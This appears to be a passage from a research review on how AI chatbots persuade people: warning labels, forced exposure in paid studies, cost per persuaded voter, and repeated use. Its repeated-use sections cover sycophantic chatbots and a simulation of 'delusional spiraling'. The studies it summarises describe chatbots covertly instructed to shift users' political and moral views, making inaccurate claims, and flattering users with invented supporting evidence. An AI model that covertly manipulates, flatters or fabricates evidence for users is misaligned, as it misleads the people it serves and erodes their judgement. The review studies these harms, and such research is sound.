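Telling people about the AI's aim made no clear difference in the conspiracy dialogues, but a warning did reduce persuasion in a study of political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI instructed to shift their views. Some first read a warning that such systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

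In the first of two experiments, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as gun sales or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

Psychologists have long known that warnings can have this effect. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) connects research on warnings with the older idea of inoculation, in which hearing a weak version of an argument helps people resist later appeals. The disclosure in the conspiracy study seemed to do little, which needs explaining.

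Part of the answer is that the two results are closer than they look. In the conspiracy study, people who knew the AI's aim changed their beliefs by 1.8 points less than people in the baseline condition. In the political study, Orchinik and Rand found that the warning reduced change by an average of 2.1 points. This was a larger share of the total because the political conversations moved people less to begin with. The 48% is an average of percentages calculated separately for each topic and style of argument. Orchinik and Rand also had far more participants, so they could detect a difference that the conspiracy study would have missed.

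The wording of the warning may matter too. Participants in the conspiracy study were told only that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning in the political study said that the AI might be leaving out the other side, which gave participants a reason to distrust it. Telling them the AI's position as well added nothing, so the point about selective information may have been what helped. But everyone in the political study who learned the AI's position also read the general warning, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

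Orchinik and Rand suggest that the effect of a warning depends on the subject matter. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of the death penalty debate, so a reader who learns that an AI is presenting only one side has good reason to discount what it says. The same knowledge is less useful to someone who believes the moon landing was faked and has just read that the flag had a rod along its top edge, because the AI's motive for mentioning the rod has no bearing on whether it was there. If this is right, warnings might protect people from one-sided advocacy while leaving them open to correction. Testing that would require a single experiment that uses the same warning for both kinds of topic.

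The warning could also have created its own demand effect. Participants who had just read that AI can manipulate people may have concluded that the researchers wanted them to resist. Some of the 48% could then be people reporting less change than they felt. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against this, because participants trying to appear sceptical would probably have lowered that rating too.

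## Would people meet this influence outside a paid study?

The people in the conspiracy dialogues may well have changed their minds, but few of them would have spent eight minutes arguing with an AI about their theory if nobody had paid them. Most experiments on AI and belief also use forced exposure, meaning they pay or require participants to attend to something they might otherwise never encounter or would ignore. An AI's effect on a population depends on how persuasive it is and how many people listen to it.

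### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller treated these as two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. Persuasion needs both:

share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

In Zaller's account, interest in politics has opposite effects on the two steps. People who follow politics closely receive many messages, but they know enough to reject the ones that clash with their views. People who ignore politics would be easier to persuade, but few messages reach them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

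| Interest in politics | Receive the message | Accept it once received | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |

A paid study makes nearly everyone receive the message, so it would find effects of 10%, 40% and 60%. These figures are too high for every group and rank the groups in the wrong order. People with little interest in politics would appear most at risk, although in this example they are the least affected. Reweighting the sample by political interest would not help, because the study has no data on who would have received the message on their own.

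### What happens once people are talking

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of the second step, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, all recruited on Prolific. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. Across 707 issues, people who had these conversations moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the AI's side than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

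Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. This suggests that many people find such conversations interesting once they have started. It doesn't show that they would start one, since these participants had already set aside time for a study.

The most persuasive conversations were also the most demanding to read. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conversations the AI made an average of 22.5 factual claims, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The extra inaccuracy makes this a clearer case of epistemic harm than persuasion alone. But outside a study, people can stop reading, and the researchers call people's willingness to continue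 a "critical bottleneck".

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans wrote about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. They then had three rounds of conversation with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to the journal's published reviews of the paper, the conversations shifted preferences by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about 34% of the shift remained after 41 days.

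The researchers later ran similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland and found larger effects. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. For the four candidates in Canada and Poland, the equivalent differences were 6 to 10 points. These figures compare two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of talking to either one compared with having no conversation.

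Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the United States because people had already heard so much about Trump. If so, what people hear from other sources limits how much an AI persuades them, even when everyone receives its message. This limit would not show up in an experiment that tested an obscure policy or ended before the other side could reply.

Participants also had little reason to be suspicious. The instructions described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, and the researchers revealed only in the debriefing that they had told the AI to persuade. A press release from Nature Asia (2025) says that participants knew this beforehand, which doesn't match the published methods. The release also cautions that the effects might not occur in real political settings. A campaign that openly offered people a chatbot would probably face more suspicion. In Orchinik and Rand's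 experiments, a warning about one-sided AI cut persuasion by about half.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both of Zaller's steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first compared chatbots with videos under forced exposure, then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a study.

Their first experiment, in December 2024, had 5,198 participants from Prolific. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower in-state college fees. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case, or a video on an unrelated topic. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research, and they based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for doorstep campaigners.

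The chatbot and the teacher's video were about equally persuasive. On a five-point scale that averaged three questions about college costs and benefits for immigrants, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. When 3,412 of the participants answered again five weeks later, the effects had fallen to 0.21 and 0.20 points, slightly more than half their original size. One version of the chatbot claimed to be a teacher from Texas called Nicole, but this made no difference.

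A three-minute video is longer than most political advertisements, so the second experiment used advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of the 5,267 participants either watched an advertisement about one of three issues or discussed the issue with the model. The table shows the immediate rise in support for the position argued, in percentage points.

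| Position argued | Chatbot | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college fees | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Transgender people should be able to use the toilets that match their gender | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| The federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour | 12.5 | 9.7 |

Averaged over the three issues, the difference between the videos and the chats was only 0.1 points. But the chats took more effort. The immigration video lasted 43 seconds, while a typical participant in the immigration chat typed 88 words and received 287 in reply. Participants were paid for their attention in both cases, so the comparison doesn't account for this difference in effort. Outside the experiment, a 43-second video has a clear advantage.

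The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues later found more persuasive than videos also wrote more. The typical participant still typed only 68 words but received between 614 and 757, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments. If people outside a study read less of a long reply, some of the gain in persuasiveness could be offset by a drop in how much they read.

### Finding people who will talk to a chatbot

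To measure the first step, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 in February 2025 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for running the model.

The researchers then tried offering people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw this advertisement, 248 took the survey, and 59% of those typed nothing. That left 102 conversations, at $2.64 each. The researchers sent out 168 gift cards, so at least 66 went to people who had typed nothing. Only 73 people had a conversation with at least two statements from the user, and counting only those raises the cost to about $3.67 each. The cheapest source was Prolific, where a conversation cost $2.39 including the participant's fee.

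To turn these prices into a cost per persuaded voter, the researchers divided them by the share of people whose opinion changes. They assumed that a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points in the long run. This is close to the average over the three immigration questions in the first experiment after five weeks, although the effect on the question about college fees alone was nearly 7 points. For the video, they used the price that campaign professionals had reported for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, which was $50 per 1,000 viewings, or 5 cents each. They also assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its effect outside the study. The sums are:

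- Chatbot, through Prolific: $2.39 / 0.05 ≈ $48
- Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1: $2.64 / 0.05 ≈ $53
- Chatbot, through an advertisement offering nothing: $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74
- Video on YouTube: $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, and nobody checked how they voted. On these figures the chatbot is cheaper, but it can reach fewer people than the video. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so the chatbot would persuade about 5,500 people if it talked to all of them. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers, and the video would persuade 21,000 of them even if it had only 1% of its original effect.

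On social media, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement (0.9%) had a conversation of at least two statements. If those conversations had an effect of 5 points, the average effect would be 0.044 points for each person who saw the advertisement. So even if the conversation worked equally well in both places, a participant in the survey experiment was over 100 times as likely to be persuaded as someone who saw the advertisement.

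### The assumption behind the ranking

Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to 1% of its survey value but left the chatbot's at 100%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. The researchers told these respondents that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 points in a survey experiment, and asked how much of this effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%.

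If both effects shrink to 14% of their original size, the experts' median estimate, the ranking reverses. The video then costs $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot costs $2.39 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $341 through Prolific, and $526 through the advertisement that offered nothing. This is only an illustration, because the experts were asked about a video, not a chatbot.

The comparison can also be made without choosing a discount for the chatbot. Let v be the share of the video's survey effect that survives outside the study, and c the share of the chatbot's:

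- Cost per voter persuaded by video = $0.05 / (0.05 × v) = $1 / v
- Cost per voter persuaded by chatbot, through Prolific = $2.39 / (0.05 × c) ≈ $48 / c

The chatbot is cheaper only if the share of its effect that it keeps (c) is at least 48 times the share that the video keeps (v). A video that keeps just over 2% of its effect is as cheap as a chatbot that keeps all of its effect, so every expert who gave a higher figure for the video was in effect predicting that the video would be cheaper. Newer models are more persuasive, but even if the chatbot's advantage on immigration in 2026 (20.3 points to 13.5) lasted, c would still have to be about 32 times v.

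Two other choices made the video look expensive. At Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 viewings, the video would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1% of its effect. The researchers also applied the 1% to the effect that remained after five weeks, although the experts had already allowed for a day of fading.

These assumptions make sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to find out whether chatbots pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods. They concluded that chatbots do not, even after favouring the chatbot at each point. But this makes the range of $48 to $74 close to the lowest defensible estimate of the cost of changing a voter's mind with AI, rather than the likely cost.

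The right discount for a chatbot is hard to guess. The 14% for videos accounts for people who look away while an advertisement plays, whereas someone typing replies to a chatbot is paying at least some attention. A referee for the study by Lin and colleagues suggested that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may also be more open to new arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, the AI had the same effect whether or not people had wanted to discuss the task, though the tasks were mostly economic decisions. Chen and colleagues compared their transcripts and found that people on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through social media, which suggests that c is below 100%. A direct test would randomly assign people who respond to an advertisement to a persuasive chat or an unrelated one.

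### How survey effects have fared in the field

In 1959, long before studies of AI persuasion, the psychologist Carl Hovland asked why experiments regularly changed people's opinions while surveys of real audiences showed that the mass media changed very few. He pointed out that an experiment has a captive audience, while people outside it mostly choose messages they already agree with. Experimenters also tended to pick issues on which opinions were easy to change, and to measure the change soon afterwards. He concluded that neither method was wrong, because researchers were using them to answer different questions.

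Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit made a closer comparison in 2010 of survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Giving people the information in a survey changed what they knew and thought. The announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole, only on people exposed to news coverage of them. Even among those people, the effects were smaller than in the surveys, and some went in the opposite direction. Part of the gap therefore arose because many people never saw the information, but those who did also seem to have accepted it less readily than people in the surveys.

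In Barabas and Jerit's comparison, people chose whether to follow the news, so those who saw the coverage may have differed from those who did not. In 2013 Jerit, Barabas and Scott Clifford dealt with this by randomly assigning people to a laboratory experiment or a field experiment on newspaper reading, run at the same time. The effects were again larger in the laboratory. Part of the reason may be that laboratory participants answered questions straight after reading, while those at home answered later.

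The most discouraging evidence for campaigns comes from Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the chatbot study, and David Broockman. In 2018 they combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. This makes the answer of 1% from one expert seem more plausible. But people's choice of president is probably the hardest to change, because most voters already know which party they prefer. People have weaker views on college fees for immigrants, and a campaign could change those more easily.

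Conversation may also keep more of its effect in the field than advertising does. In an earlier field experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that a doorstep conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people for months. Chen and colleagues modelled their chatbot on such conversations, so the finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade with a chatbot. However, a canvasser at the door is harder to ignore than an advertisement on a phone, and the doorstep result applies only to people who opened the door.

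Together, these studies justify expecting political messages that campaigns push at people to have much less effect outside paid studies than in them. They do not establish a single figure for the reduction, and none of them involved a medium that people seek out for their own reasons.

### When people ask the chatbot first

People already consult chatbots unprompted, whereas the cost calculations assume that someone has to pay to start each conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six of the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one user in a thousand, an invented figure, raised a contested political question each day, there would be 121,000 such conversations a day. Nine days of these would roughly match the 1.1 million conversations that the researchers expected from showing their paid advertisement to 130 million American adults. Many of those users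 live outside the United States, but even a very small share of users could produce as many conversations as the advertisement.

We lack evidence on what share of people's real conversations with AI could sway their political views. In 2026 Chen and colleagues wrote that people increasingly rely on AI for political information and election advice, but they gave no figures. Counting political questions would not be enough, because asking which party's tax plan is better leaves far more room for persuasion than asking for the date of an election.

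An ordinary answer is also shorter than the conversations in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200-word persuasive messages, about the length of a typical chatbot reply. Reading one moved people by 6.1 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a full conversation. So a single reply could still have much of the measured effect if it were as one-sided as those messages.

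Most replies are probably not that one-sided, because nobody has told the chatbot to win an argument. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the GPT model without special instructions did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme. People who already use chatbots on their own don't have to be recruited, but the answers they get would still have to be slanted, deliberately or by accident. Chen and colleagues worry about malicious actors who gain control of a widely used system. Each extra conversation would cost these actors almost nothing, so the cost per persuaded voter would no longer measure the danger. Their obstacles would be getting control and avoiding detection.

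People who notice that an AI is biased can stop using it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effect of making an AI seem politically biased before it challenged people's misconceptions. In the stronger of two versions, participants found the AI less persuasive (by 0.31 SD) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 SD). Distrust therefore probably also made them less likely to receive further messages from an AI. The drop in willingness was small and self-reported, and a bias that nobody noticed would not cause this distrust.

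AI-written arguments can also reach people who never open a chatbot. One experiment, for example, posted them in Reddit discussions. Campaigns could use AI to write a video script or thousands of social media posts, and would then pay the same to recruit an audience as they do now. Chen and colleagues tested only chatbots, but note that flooding social media might be cheaper.

Forced exposure is therefore a serious problem for studies in which an AI argues for a position that people did not ask to hear about, including those that found a benefit. Someone convinced of a conspiracy theory has little reason to seek out an AI that will argue against it, so the kind of conversation that reduced belief in Costello and colleagues' study may reach few of the people who need it, unless they happen to ask a chatbot about their theory. Forced exposure matters less for studies of flattery, because people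 who describe a quarrel to a chatbot without being paid to will still receive whatever agreement the model gives. How often people do this is also uncertain.

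## What happens when people use AI repeatedly for weeks or months?

Outside experiments, people who use chatbots usually come back to them, but most of the experiments described so far tested a single session and mostly measured outcomes straight afterwards. Such results could mislead in three ways. The effect may fade within days, in which case the study overstates the harm. It may accumulate if each conversation adds to what remains of the previous one's effect, in which case the study understates the harm. Or people may learn to discount what the AI says once they notice how often it agrees with them, so that the twentieth conversation affects them much less than the first.

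### When repeated effects level off

A simple model combines fading with accumulation. Suppose each conversation shifts a belief by e points, and a fraction r of the total shift survives until the next conversation. The total is e after one conversation, e + re after two and e + re + r²e after three. It keeps growing by smaller and smaller amounts towards a ceiling:

ceiling = e / (1 − r)

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment on immigration, the chatbot's effect was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, of which 0.21 remained five weeks later. The share remaining was therefore r = 0.21 / 0.36 ≈ 0.58. With one such conversation every five weeks, the effect would build up to 0.36 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.86 points, about 2.4 times the effect of a single conversation.

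The model adds the same amount for every conversation, which can't be right for frequent use. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 90% of it remains after a week, and the total effect of weekly conversations would level off at about 3.5 points, nearly the whole distance between the ends of a five-point scale. With daily conversations, it would level off at more than 20 points, which is impossible. So for people who talk to a chatbot every day, later conversations must add less than the first, if only because people have heard the arguments before or have little room left to move on the scale.

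Effects may also fade unevenly. If an effect drops quickly in the first week and then hardly at all, what is left after five weeks might last for years, and the ceiling would be higher than the formula suggests. In the conspiracy dialogues, the fall in belief lasted at least two months. When r is close to 1, the formula gives no useful ceiling.

The result would change more if people responded less to each successive conversation (habituation) or grew to trust the AI more. The table shows the total shift just after each conversation if r stays at 0.58 but each conversation has either 20% less effect than the one before or 10% more. Both percentages are invented.

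| Conversation | Same effect each time | 20% weaker each time | 10% stronger each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2nd | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3rd | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 5th | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| 10th | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.79 |

All three columns start at 0.36, so researchers cannot distinguish them with a single-session experiment. A follow-up survey doesn't help much, because it measures how much of the first effect remains, not whether a second conversation would have as large an effect. To measure that, researchers have to bring people back to talk to the AI again.

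### Moral judgements after two weeks

Some effects of a single session hardly fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed badly. Participants then discussed eight of the acts with chatbots. For four acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to make the participant more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot avoided discussing morality. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

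| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided the moral question | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the evidence is weak. Ratings straight after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly in either direction. Ratings of acts discussed with the neutral chatbot also drifted down slightly. After subtracting that drift, the move towards leniency was 0.47 points at both times, so it persisted without growing.

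The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression to the mean could also produce some of the measured shift. The stable average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Some people may also have remembered the answer they gave after the conversation and repeated it, which would make any shift look more durable than it was.

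The effect was also quite narrow. Participants also rated how severely each person deserved punishment, and the chatbot's overall influence on those ratings was no longer detectable after two weeks. A shift that lasts only on the question the chatbot argued about may matter less than one that spreads to related judgements.

### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested repeated conversations in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 US adults on Prolific, matching the census mix of age, gender and ethnicity, and report results for 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or a control group that only filled in surveys at the start and end.

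People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had built around potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do harm. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and started each conversation with no record of earlier ones. The researchers made the neutral version by running every reply through the model a second time to remove validating language.

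Of the people with a chatbot, 84.3% completed all 12 sessions, and 90% of the control group completed both surveys. Dropout did not differ significantly across conditions. Retention was good for a study of this length, and it helps that the main results compare one chatbot with another rather than with the control group. The table gives the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups in standard deviations.

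| Outcome | Sycophantic minus neutral | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No |

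The two significant effects are small. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but less strongly. This preference shifted early in the study and then stayed about the same, so the effect seems to level off quickly rather than build up week by week.

The most important result for epistemic harm is that people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views after each session than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty also did not grow over the three weeks. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, a single conversation with a validating chatbot had made people more certain of their political views, so one might have expected 12 conversations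 to do at least as much.

The null result rules out strong accumulation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people about 0.07 SD more certain of their choices than the baseline one did. If each of 12 conversations added that much and none of it faded, the total would be 0.84 SD. With around 340 people in each group, Ibrahim and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, but they could easily have missed one that stayed at 0.07 SD.

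But the topic usually changed from one session to the next, and people rated how certain they were about that day's problem. The study could therefore have detected people becoming more sure of themselves in general, but not becoming more certain of one particular belief. That might happen to someone who asks a chatbot about the same failing marriage every night for three weeks, rather than about 12 separate problems.

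Participants showed some signs of growing trust in the AI. They felt better understood by it as the weeks went on, and this feeling rose more steeply in the sycophantic group. That group also reported stronger intentions to act on their chatbot's advice, which was more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice. In human relationships, feeling understood is associated with benefits for how people see themselves and others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such benefits here. The sycophantic group was no humbler than the neutral group and felt no better understood by other people.

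In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the same team found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison in their live chats about conflicts, so this result makes it more likely that their critical chatbot produced much of the difference they found. But the two teams asked different questions, and people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

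Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people briefly try all three chatbots and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Everyone in the three-week study had the same number of sessions, but in real use the people who most enjoy flattery may also come back most often.

### Assigned conditions and chosen use

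*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people chose how much to talk to a chatbot and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. None of these is a measure of belief, though someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot may also find it harder to question what it tells them.

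The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

Heavy users of a chatbot can finish a study lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up in the second week. They talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and finish the study with an average loneliness of 3.5 out of 5. The other 80 use it for 5 minutes a day and finish at 2.0. The heavy users are then 1.5 points lonelier than the light users.

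Random assignment would spread the break-ups evenly, so average loneliness would be 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.3 in every condition, and comparing the conditions would correctly show no effect. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not fix the comparison between heavy and light users, because the break-ups happened after that loneliness was measured.

The correlation that Fang and colleagues found could also arise because heavy use harms people, or because heavy use and loneliness each increase the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use AI, for example by asking some to talk to it for 5 minutes a day and others for 30.

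The study found no differences between conditions, but everyone in it had a chatbot, so this shows only that the versions had similar effects or that any differences were too small to detect. If every version had made people lonelier by the same amount, the study would still have found no differences.

### Right answers without better judgement

Repeated use might also help people, because a chatbot that corrects their mistakes could teach them to spot similar ones on their own. Its benefits would then grow with practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news stories over a month.

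Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, two of each. They then discussed the same items for up to nine rounds with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the correct answer. After judging those items again, they judged new ones without help. Of the 105 people recruited on Prolific, 28 dropped out and 10 more failed attention checks, leaving 67 (64%).

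With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The study has two measures of what they could do without it, and they give different answers:

- On new items straight after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.
- At the start of a session, before using the chatbot, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

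The second measure is the better test of lasting skill, because by then people had been without the chatbot for two weeks. The interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that their skill declined, but a rise of more than about 2 points is unlikely. If the items in each session were equally difficult, people learned very little from the chatbot, even though it had raised their accuracy by 21 points while they were using it.

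The larger fall straight after using the chatbot is harder to interpret. Rani and colleagues think it reflects short-term dependence on the AI or mental fatigue. Fatigue would have lowered accuracy in the first session too, so it could explain the fall alone only if it got worse from one session to the next, as it might if people grew bored with the study. Accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items. If people had become more inclined to call everything real, they would have got more of the real items right, but accuracy on those did not improve. They seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, or to have stopped trying as hard.

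The study had no group that did the same tasks for a month without AI, so we cannot tell whether boredom was enough to explain the decline. Because the researchers compared each person with themselves, the 38 people missing from the analysis could not have created the decline by dropping out, though they might have responded differently if they had stayed.

The transcripts give some evidence of growing trust. Participants' agreement with the AI, which the researchers measured by counting certain phrases, rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. This was not necessarily over-reliance, because the researchers had removed the six news items that their system got wrong in testing. The AI was therefore almost always right, and agreeing with it was the best way to be accurate. It is unclear whether participants would have agreed as readily with a mistaken AI.

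Participants were poor judges of their own progress. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as having started sceptical and come to believe that the AI was teaching them, but the group as a whole had not improved. One of the 18 complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, and by the last session credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories.

Some styles of conversation may teach better than others. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse at spotting fakes during the conversation but better on their own afterwards. The study did not randomize the style of conversation, so this correlation has the same weakness as the link between heavy use and loneliness. The researchers also looked for links with 21 strategies, so a few would be likely to appear by chance.

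### A loop between user and chatbot

None of these studies followed one belief through a long series of conversations, which is how the most alarming reported cases develop. In these cases, known as delusional spiraling, a user becomes convinced of something outlandish over weeks of talking to a chatbot. Researchers cannot ethically try to cause this in an experiment, so Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

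Their simulated user is unsure whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each round:

- The user states an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
- The chatbot draws two facts, such as news reports. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
- The chatbot replies with one claim. An impartial reply passes on one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
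- The user updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The next opinion she states depends on the new belief, and the chatbot supports that opinion too, creating a feedback loop. The chatbot does not aim to convince her of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues varied π, the share of replies that were sycophantic, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

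Each claim multiplies the user's odds in favour of the side it supports by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. To go from even odds to 99% confidence in the falsehood, she has to hear 12 more claims for it than against it, since 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever becomes this confident is (0.4 / 0.6)¹² ≈ 0.8%. In the simulations, the rate was significantly higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. The other half of the users became just as certain of the truth, because they happened to lean that way early on.

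To check that the loop mattered, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, whatever the user had said. It also misled some users, but at every level of π above zero it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user states the false opinion, a chatbot that always tries to please but can report only true facts can still support it unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears support for the falsehood 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial source. Once she thinks the false answer is about 71% likely, the replies favour it on average, even though they are all true. The same selection of evidence misled people in Batista and Griffiths' number game, but here it happens repeatedly.

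Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects the chatbot is sycophantic and tries to estimate how sycophantic it is. She was much harder to mislead, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50% the risk fell, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when every statement is true. So learning to discount the AI, the third possibility, protects people best against crude flattery.

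### How much real users resemble the simulated one

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit applies only to people who treat the chatbot's replies as evidence. Someone who ignores the chatbot cannot be misled by it, though they also learn nothing from it.

The result depends heavily on the user treating each reply as new and independent evidence. This is the levelling-off model with r = 1, where the effect of earlier replies never fades and the hundredth reply counts for as much as the first. A real person may notice that the chatbot is repeating itself, or forget most of what it wrote last week. Either would slow the spiral and might stop it.

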